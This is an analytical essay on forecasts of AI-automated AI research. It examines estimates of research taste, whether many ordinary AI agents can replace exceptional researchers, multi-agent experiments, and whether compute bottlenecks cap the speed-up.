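For example, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, and the best in a thousand is about three. If every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, someone who thinks the best researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median one should also think the best has about 2.1 times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile. The answers fitted this pattern well. Assuming a population of 1,000 researchers, a standard deviation near the top was worth 1.01 times as much as the average one between the median and the top.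 Assuming a population of 100, it was worth 0.95 times as much.

This gives the lognormal distribution some support, but it shows only that twelve people's guesses are consistent with each other, and the guesses could all be too high or too low.

The AI 2027 forecast used an earlier survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the company's best person and one where everyone was as good as its median person. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and everything else.

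The two estimates for taste, 3.25x and 3.7x, are close, but neither strongly confirms the other. Both surveys were tiny and came from the same circle of forecasters, and none of the respondents had seen a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher. Friends of people who write about an intelligence explosion may also think about research in similar ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4x for the overall effect before they saw the answers, so at least the survey didn't just reproduce their guess.

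The salary differences they also cite add little evidence that researchers vary a lot in ability, since the superstar effect can turn a small difference in skill into a huge difference in pay.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, August 2026) reports that Lifland has since raised his estimate from 3.7x to 4x because of a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. Halstead chose 4.35x, partly for the same reason, and Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 4x.

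Halstead also mentioned a preliminary result from P-Zero in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks whose answers can be verified. A test like this could eventually replace opinions with measurements, but P-Zero hadn't published it at the time, so outsiders couldn't check it. Verifiable tasks are also where AI systems have done best so far.

### Beyond the best human

Forecasters also use these numbers to estimate the speedup from AI systems that are better than any human researcher. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median and corresponds to a 3.7x speedup, each standard deviation multiplies the pace by the cube root of 3.7, or about 1.55. Two standard deviations then give 1.55², or about 2.4x, and nine give 3.7³, or about 50x. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates under the same three-standard-deviation assumption.

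| Estimate | Top researcher | One standard deviation | Two | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, survey on taste alone | 3.25x | 1.48x | 2.19x | 34x |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 3.7x | 1.55x | 2.39x | 51x |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, August 2026 | 4x | 1.59x | 2.52x | 64x |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 4.35x | 1.63x | 2.66x | 82x |

The model uses nine standard deviations because of how it defines its next milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher". The gap between this system and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best and the median. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, the system is six above the best human and therefore nine above the median.

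The 50x figure is a guess far outside the data. In a normal distribution, only about one person in nine billion billion is nine standard deviations above the median, so no human population could supply an example. The survey can suggest that greater ability brings steady gains between the median and the best in a thousand, but it can't show that those gains continue for about another six standard deviations.

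The result also depends on what respondents meant by the best researcher. If they were thinking of the best in a hundred, who is only about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, each standard deviation gives a speedup of about 1.75x, and nine give almost 160x. That would triple the forecast for superhuman systems.

The model has a ceiling on taste, so gains shrink as AI systems approach it. But the ceiling is another guess, and the AI Futures Project says such limits usually don't greatly affect the path to superintelligence. They probably also do little to correct the 50x if it is wrong.

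Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research ability could go well beyond the human range. They see no sign that returns to ability are falling near the top, and they think it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were at the limit of what is possible. They suggest that among a thousand or a million Earths, one would have a researcher whose research taste was perhaps ten times better than that of today's best.

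The general argument is reasonable, but the tenfold figure is hard to get from a lognormal distribution. If today's best researcher is one in a thousand, the best from a million Earths would be one in a billion, or about six standard deviations above the median. If taste rises 3.7x for every three standard deviations, that person would have slightly less than four times the taste of today's best. A factor of ten would require exceptional ability to be more common, or more valuable, than it is in the model.

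METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts rapid automation without this extrapolation. Its forecast does not rely on superhuman research taste.

### The disagreement over 2.5x and 6.25x

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Houlden instead convert better researchers into an equivalent number of additional ones. As an illustration, Davidson supposes that raising everyone's ability by one standard deviation helps as much as tripling the number of researchers, and that tripling the number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Raising ability by two standard deviations would then make progress 1.5², or 2.25, times as fast.

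Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius. He converts only a small improvement in quality into extra people, then assumes that every further improvement of the same size has the same effect. So at high levels of quality, the "extra researchers" are only a unit of measurement. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than taste, but both methods assume that each step up in ability multiplies progress by a constant factor.

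Davidson's central settings implied that each tenfold increase in effective training compute would make research about four times as fast. In an online discussion of the paper, he calculated that the AI 2027 survey implied research only about 1.5 times as fast for the same increase. His calculation used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how much more effective compute it takes to turn an AI that matches a weaker human expert into one that matches a stronger expert.

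Another participant pointed out that Davidson had used the wrong figure from the survey, 2.5x instead of 6.25x. Davidson agreed, and his result rose from about 1.5x to 2.2x. Both results are consistent with a gap of about 200-fold in effective compute between the two levels of expert, since 10^2.3 ≈ 200, 2.5^(1/2.3) ≈ 1.5 and 6.25^(1/2.3) ≈ 2.2.

The right figure depends on the starting point. The 6.25x figure applies when a company replaces copies of an AI that matches its median researcher with copies of one that matches its best, which is the change Davidson wanted to model. A human laboratory already has a mixture of researchers, so it would gain only part of the 6.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that going from all median researchers to a real mixture speeds up research by 2.5x, and that going from the mixture to all best speeds it up by another 2.5x.

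The relevant figure for an existing laboratory's gain is therefore 2.5x, but it is also the less certain of the two. None of the eight respondents gave it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 90% range of 1.25x to 5x around it.

Even the corrected 2.2x is well below Davidson's 4x. Part of the difference may be that Greenblatt assumed a company would use some of its extra effective compute to run more or faster copies, not only smarter ones. The participant who spotted the error thought 4x was still within reasonable uncertainty.

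Davidson also suspects that comparisons between humans understate what an AI better than everyone could do. Even for the best researchers in a field, others of similar ability have usually already found many of the easiest ideas. An AI clearly ahead of everyone would find many ideas that were easy for it but nearly impossible for anyone before it. He speculates that moving from the tenth-best researcher to the best might help as much as moving from the median to the best, which would make each step near the top worth much more than the survey suggests.

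The twelve-person survey is a partial check on whether returns rise sharply near the top. If they did, respondents should have valued a standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the best noticeably more than one lower down, but their answers showed no such rise. However, the 90th percentile of 1,000 people is the hundredth-best, so the survey could easily miss an effect that begins around the tenth-best. The effect would also matter most after AI systems had passed the best humans, and much less when they had only just matched them.

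### What a single number leaves out

Forecasters tend to get larger estimates of a speed-up when they ask people about its parts and multiply the answers than when they ask about the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a March 2024 survey in which five current or former staff of frontier AI companies imagined that each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5x, but multiplying their estimates for the separate benefits gave an average of about 14x. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the separate benefits of a superhuman AI researcher, they got 417x, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25x, based on other methods. The 3.25x for taste alone is also an estimate of one part, so multiplying it by other gains could exaggerate the total.

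Taste may also be several abilities. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, such as choosing a problem or noticing that an odd result deserves attention, from tactical taste, such as designing an experiment that separates two explanations. A laboratory's best researcher may excel at only one kind, or only in one area of research. A laboratory that gave everyone the tactical skill of its best experimenter could still spend a year on the wrong problem.

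*Research is exploration*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's model, argues that taste comes from experience with experiments and loses value as research moves into unfamiliar areas. A researcher who knew exactly which changes helped small models in 2022 may have poor instincts about reasoning models. If this is right, an AI system would have to keep learning from new experiments to stay at the top level. Taste and throughput would then be less separate than the formula implies, and a shortage of experiments would eventually damage both.

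The plain average is probably the least realistic part of the model. Under it, the best researcher in a laboratory of 1,000 people contributes 3.7 of about 1,100 parts, or roughly a third of one percent. But senior researchers often decide what everyone else works on. The model's developers accepted this criticism and said they had intended to replace the average but hadn't had time.

With this corrected, the argument about elite researchers would imply that the more a laboratory already relies on its few best people, the less it gains in quality by giving everyone their judgement. If the best researcher already chooses every experiment and everyone else carries them out, replacing the others with people of equal taste would hardly improve the choices. The laboratory could still gain if its best people were too busy to think carefully about every choice, which is probably true of many research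 leaders, but the benefit would come from having more of their attention, not from better judgement than the laboratory had before.

For taste alone, the gain from raising everyone to the level of the best researchers depends on how much the laboratory already benefits from them. If they count only for their share of the average, the gain is about 3.4x. If the laboratory already gets half of the benefit, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for overall quality, the gain is the square root of 3.7, or about 1.9x.

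Copies of the best researcher would also be less varied than a staff of different people who are all equally good. Copies share the same blind spots, while a colleague with a different background might notice a mistake they miss. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this loss of variety would multiply the laboratory's speed by somewhere between 0.28x and 0.95x, which they call a wild guess. Any figure below 0.4x would outweigh the 2.5x gain from quality and make the laboratory slower than it was with its original staff. At 0.28x, it would run at 0.7x its original speed.

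Their forecast of a 25x speed-up in software progress depends more on the speed and number of AI researchers than on their quality. They attribute about 7x to AI researchers working 30 times as fast, and another 3x to having 30 times as many of them. Multiplying these by the 2.5x for quality gives about 52x, and the loss of diversity roughly halves it.

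## Can many ordinary AI researchers replace a few exceptional ones?

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, most of the speed-up comes from the number of AI researchers and how fast they work, and only a small part comes from their quality. If speed and numbers matter that much, laboratories might not have to wait for AI systems as good as their best people, because they could run thousands of copies of a merely competent one.

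Two participants in an online forum argued about this in January 2025. The first thought that laboratories already had as much mid-level labour as they could use, since they had plenty of money and would have hired more engineers if a shortage had been holding them back. In this participant's view, laboratories lacked computing power and senior people who could tell which ideas would work in a very large model. AI systems without that judgement might double the pace of progress but wouldn't multiply it by ten.

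The second participant replied that most of the labour in AI research is engineering, and that lots of people have some research taste. No laboratory could have hired a workforce like this, because the AI copies would be nearly free, run around the clock and work ten times as fast as people. The participant estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, would cost about $400,000 a year if each worked a quarter of the time. That is close to the pay of one junior researcher at OpenAI. With so much help, senior researchers could also be much pickier about the work they accepted.

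A senior software developer in the debate doubted that many ordinary researchers could replace a few exceptional ones. The developer had never led a team more than about five times as productive as the developer working alone, and had sometimes found that managing junior staff took more work than doing the job alone.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. OpenAI's agents now put in several workdays for every day a researcher works, so laboratories had a use for more mid-level labour. But Naam points out that OpenAI's use of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. The first participant would expect this gap if computing power or judgement were the main constraint. The agents may also have made each experiment more informative, which a count of experiments would not show.

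Another argument from the debate is that Amdahl's law applies when progress requires both the research AI speeds up and the research it doesn't. Suppose two lines of research are equally promising, and AI systems speed up one 30-fold but are useless for the other. If a laboratory needs both, the total speed-up is only about 1.9x. If either is enough, everyone can move to the first line, and progress could be more than ten times as fast, depending on how soon that line runs out of good ideas. So it matters a great deal whether routine improvements can replace rare insights or only support them.

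### How good is the best of many tries?

Large numbers help most when only the best idea counts. Suppose the quality of a competent researcher's ideas follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 100 independent ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Even the best of a billion would be only about 6.1 better.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use an approximation for this:

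expected best of N tries ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

where μ is the average quality and σ is the standard deviation. It is accurate only for very large N, and gives 3.0 instead of 2.5 for 100 tries. But it makes clear why quality is hard to replace. A better average raises the result by the full amount, while the number of tries counts only through the square root of a logarithm.

Suppose a star researcher's ideas are on average two standard deviations better than a competent researcher's. If the star has ten ideas, the best will be about 3.5 standard deviations above the competent average. Competent researchers would need about 3,000 independent ideas to match it. That would take a lot of people, but an AI system could easily produce 3,000 ideas.

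Copies of one AI system don't have independent ideas, however. If half of the variance in quality is shared, because the copies have the same training and blind spots, more tries can exploit only the other half. The gain is multiplied by √0.5, so the best of 100 tries is on average only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 16 independent tries. If the star's own ideas are equally correlated, the copies need roughly 90,000 ideas to match the star's ten. In Ho's imaginary laboratory, where every very good researcher gets the same two insights, extra copies add nothing.

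AI agents tend to think alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Mixing different agents seems to help. According to *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two different agents matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks.

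Someone also has to recognise the best idea. Suppose a laboratory ranks 100 ideas with a cheap test whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' true quality. On average, the top-ranked idea will be only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean (0.5 × 2.5). A judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality would pick one about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. To match that with the cheap test, the laboratory would need more than 150,000 ideas. So a laboratory with plenty of ordinary ideas still needs either good judgement or many expensive tests.

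AI agents have trouble with this step too. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "verification gap" in which more parallel tries make it more likely that at least one answer is right, but the agents often fail to choose it. Anthropic found a similar weakness in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options. Each agent had only some of the facts, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong option. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

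A large group of weaker AI agents might be much more useful if one strong agent makes the final decision. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes experiments with teams of AI agents in which the final decision-maker's ability mattered as much as the number of agents.

The bell curve may also understate what an exceptional researcher can do, because it treats ideas as random draws. Cunningham (2025) argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if there were no pattern to which ideas work, AI wouldn't help at all, and progress would depend on how many ideas people could test. If there is a pattern, a researcher who understands it can skip most of the bad ideas.

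### Ideas that are out of reach

With a bell curve, enough tries will eventually produce an idea of any quality. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that some ideas are completely out of reach for a given AI system. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person picks more slowly but can reach them all. The equation is

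apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share of apples that the robot can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI work, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and AI agents find apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, and AI agents can reach 40 of them. Humans pick about 10% of the remaining apples for each $1 million spent, while agents pick the apples they can reach ten times as fast for the same money. The first $1 million spent on agents yields 25 apples, the second 9 and the third 3, and more spending on agents can't bring the total above 40.

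Once the laboratory has spent about $1.8 million on agents, about 67 apples are left, and people become a better investment than more of the same agents. With another $1 million, it could pick about 4 more apples using the same agents, 6 using people, or 17 using better agents that could reach 60 of the original 100.

One agent may therefore be as good as one person, but adding a second agent will help less than adding a second person. Each new generation of AI systems brings a burst of improvements that soon runs out. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that, in March 2026, agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to an already well-optimised algorithm.

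Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an agent spend about two days looking for ways to train a small language model faster. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking, and many only adjusted settings.

METR, where both Cunningham and Shetty work, similarly finds that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Some of its evidence comes from benchmarks published in 2024 and 2025, so the budget at which people overtake agents has probably risen since. METR expects that returns to spending on agents will eventually stop falling faster than returns to spending on people.

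The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions that people can reach every apple, that finding one apple doesn't make another easier to find, and that a shortage of computing power never holds anyone back. The model also covers only agents that work alone, not those that help people work faster. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge most of these simplifications.

The argument about ordinary researchers depends most on the assumption that a thousand of them can't solve a problem that is too hard for any one of them. But people can often solve such problems together, and there is some evidence that AI agents can too.

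### Experiments with many agents

In an October 2026 essay, Naam reviews what happens when many agents work in parallel. He concludes that more agents can solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones. He gives three reasons: agents coordinate badly, they think alike, and some problems have steps that must be done in order.

In the clearest evidence Naam found on larger teams, each tenfold increase in the number of agents produced at best the same gain as the previous one. People who forecast an intelligence explosion usually assume much larger gains. According to Naam, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

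Wang and colleagues ran one of the most detailed experiments of this kind. They had up to 100 agents work for 12 hours on one of 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips or writing a formal mathematical proof. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. A program scored every attempt, so nobody had to judge which was best.

When the agents worked alone, the first 50 achieved 81–100% of the improvement that all 100 did. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared their findings on a forum, beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. One team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. It also did worse than a single team of 64.

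The largest difference was on a task in formal mathematics, where the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. This suggests that agents working together can do better than the best of many working alone, contrary to the apple-picking model.

Wang and colleagues also compared these small-model teams with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal cost, which comes close to directly testing whether many ordinary researchers can replace a few exceptional ones. The teams beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks. On the mathematics task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent did better than one team of ten, but eight teams scored 52, while five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which cost the same, scored 48.

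Quantity therefore made up for quality about half the time, but the conditions were very favourable. Perfect scoring removed the need for taste, and none of the tasks required agents to choose a worthwhile problem. Ordinary and exceptional researchers may also differ much more than these two models do.

Giving agents more time helped less than adding a second agent. On one data classification task, doubling an agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points. This weakens the argument that speed can make up for ability, since an agent that works ten times as fast will also get stuck in a tenth of the time. But this is only one task, and stronger models may use the extra time better.

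Other studies also found that returns fall as teams grow. Li, Gu and Cai (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of copies of one model and found that adding agents sometimes made results worse, because the agents had to spend more effort coordinating. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests in which a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team with the same total computing power. But those tests used older models on text-based reasoning problems, which are very different from a long research project.

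The most famous example of a swarm is OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. To find out how much the large number of agents helped, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to, say, 100 agents and see how far they got.

### Dividing up the work

Defenders of the copying argument reply that these experiments mostly measure the wrong thing. A laboratory with 1,000 AI researchers would give them 1,000 different problems instead of giving them all the same one and keeping the best answer. Two copies that would have had the same idea about one problem can still do useful work on two different problems.

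Naam's comparison between the experiments and the forecasts is open to a good objection, because the experiments mostly measure how much the answer to one problem improves, while the forecasts are about how many improvements a whole research programme produces. Naam himself says that doubling the number of agents can double output when the jobs are independent.

In one example of such work, Anthropic gave 45 copies of its Mythos Preview model a shared forum and had them search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents specialised in different kinds of flaws and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, 266 in total. Agents that worked independently on parts of the code chosen in advance found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and had less code to search. In the same parts of the code, the two approaches found a similar number of flaws per token.

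Model quality mattered here too. When Anthropic ran the coordinated search with Opus 4.8, a less capable model, the agents found only 41 flaws, although the two groups may not have used the same number of tokens.

Dividing the work is much harder when the pieces have to fit together. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game. With some older models, larger groups combined a smaller share of their work because their code changes often conflicted. Newer models mostly avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and combined most of its work. All the games were bad, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste.

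AI research probably falls between these two cases. A laboratory can test many small changes separately, but it eventually has to combine them in one model, and a change that works alone may interfere with another.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that some research steps can't happen at the same time. A factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can shorten this process, and AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results without years of training. But there is still a limit to how many researchers can do useful work at once.

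Trammell suggests measuring that limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much improved coordination tools would help.

The case for copying an AI researcher is strongest when the original is exceptional. A laboratory that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates, but the thousandth copy of a talented researcher is as good as the first. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could study different subjects and develop new ideas.

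The shared blind spots would still be a problem. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects the problem to shrink because developers can alter an AI system far more easily than a human brain and could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Copies of a competent researcher offer less that is new than copies of a laboratory's best researcher, because no laboratory can hire a thousand people as good as its best. Laboratories can already hire additional competent researchers if they pay enough, so copies at that level mainly make research cheaper and faster.

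## Would limited computing power hold back even the best AI researchers?

Brilliant AI systems could plan experiments better than people do, but they would still need scarce computing power to run them. Once the plans were as good as possible, more thinking wouldn't help, and they would have to wait for results. Progress might even slow then, because each new idea takes more experiments to find as the easy ones run out.

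Experiments already seem to use most of the computing power that laboratories set aside for research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the individual answers from the March 2024 survey in which five AI researchers imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company has extra chips to run the copies.

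Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. They estimated how long the copies would need to make a given number of years' progress:

| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 years' in 4–5; 30 years' in 10 | 1.5x; 2–2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3x |
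| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 years' in 3–4 | 10x; 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 years' in 1–2 | 3x; 5–10x |

Forethought summarises these answers as 2x to 20x, although the lowest is 1.5x. Even 20x is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. Researcher 4 expected the gain to shrink over a longer period, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

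The interviewers found these people through their own professional networks and think the group mostly represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. A less optimistic group might have given lower numbers.

The copies in the scenario are no more skilled than the people they replace, so the estimates reflect their number and speed. When the interviewers also asked how much time better-designed experiments would save, two researchers expected the experimental part of a project to go at most 15% faster, while two others expected it to go at least twice as fast. One researcher argued that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case the copies might find more of them.

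### A formula for the limit

Economists often describe this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Each is measured relative to today, so all three now equal 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. If σ is 1 or more, extra labour always helps, though perhaps by less and less.

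Suppose labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With compute fixed at 1, ten times as much labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the pace. As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the pace, Y, approaches 1/0.5, or 2. At an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−4), or 16. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL), which has no ceiling.

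| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 8.2x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 30x | No ceiling |

With equal weights, the interviewees' average estimate of about 5x corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7. If half of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which the copies wouldn't speed up, software progress would have to be nine times as fast for overall progress to be five times as fast. That corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8.

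These results also depend on the weight given to compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute therefore has a weight of two-thirds, the ceilings fall from 2x to 1.5x and from 16x to about 5x. Even at an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling, 900 times the labour would make progress about 10 times as fast instead of 30. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that a weight this high cuts the returns to research labour by a factor of about three. With returns that low, software progress could not keep accelerating on its own.

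### Better judgement raises the ceiling

In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste multiplies the combined output of labour and compute, so it also multiplies the ceiling. With the project's estimate of 3.7x for the best researcher in a thousand, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2x to 7.4x.

Suppose a laboratory can run only 100 experiments a month. Adding thousands of competent researchers could give it cleaner code and more carefully prepared experiments, but still only 100 results. If its original staff instead learned to choose experiments as well as the best researcher, they could learn as much from those 100 as they used to learn from 370.

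The more compute limits research, the harder it is to make up for lower-quality researchers by adding more of them. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, a laboratory would need about 14 times as much labour of the old quality to match a 3.7x improvement in research taste. With an elasticity of 0.8, it would need about 26 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount would be enough, because adding labour alone could at most double research output.

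This partly supports the argument about top researchers. If compute is a tight limit, a million competent AI researchers might not change the pace much, but a small number with excellent judgement could. However, this holds only if taste makes each experiment more valuable. If an exceptional researcher is just equivalent to 3.7 ordinary ones, taste multiplies only L and the ceiling stays at 2x. The interviewee who thought random variation limits the choice of experiments would expect a gain well below 3.7x.

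### What is the elasticity for AI research?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate the elasticity from data. They used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute and a company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

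The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depends on what kind of computing power researchers are assumed to need. If any kind will do, the estimate is 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute and there would be no ceiling. If researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments.

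The two versions give different results because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing power halves, the largest training run grows tenfold, and an AI company moves much of its budget from salaries to computing power. If the company needs computing power but not full-size experiments, it has bought far more of what it needs as the price fell, which suggests that computing power can replace labour. But a full-size experiment now costs five times as much, and if the company does need those experiments, it has kept paying for them despite the higher price, which suggests that labour can't replace them.

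Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate depends only on how the number of employees changed with wages, computing prices and training compute. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although it may define experiments more broadly. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

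The first version is also fragile, with only 27 yearly observations. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate fell to 1.49. When they calculated computing prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but only a value below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, though, the ceiling at 0.89 would be over 300x, too high to matter much at first.

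There seems to be no better estimate yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote in September 2026, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive and lists no newer ones. The paper suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

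Managers' answers would have to be very precise to settle the question. If researchers and computing power have equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 33% when the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, 39% when it is 0.8, 41% when it is 1 and 47% when it is 2.58. An error of a few percentage points could therefore hide whether the pace has a low ceiling or none. An experiment with 50 times as much AI labour would be much more informative, and laboratories may soon be able to run one.

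In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on whether compute would limit progress mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments and might get better at it. For simplicity, their main calculation of how fast progress could accelerate leaves out compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also leaves out experiment compute, though it acknowledges that this could hold back progress. Forecasts that leave out compute show what could happen if it isn't a serious limit, so they can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

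### Why the limit might not matter early on

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a lack of compute probably wouldn't stop AI progress from accelerating until a late stage. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply that, if compute stayed fixed, adding research labor could speed up progress by a maximum of between about 2x and 100x. Epoch AI, for example, used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a maximum of about 5x if labor and compute are weighted equally. Davidson thinks such figures are a poor guide to AI research.

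Existing estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital may not apply to AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And they tend to cover short periods, when a company can't do much to reorganise. Over decades, industries find ways to use whatever has become plentiful, and the elasticity seems to be closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

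Davidson also argues that better software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that those models use more compute each year. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

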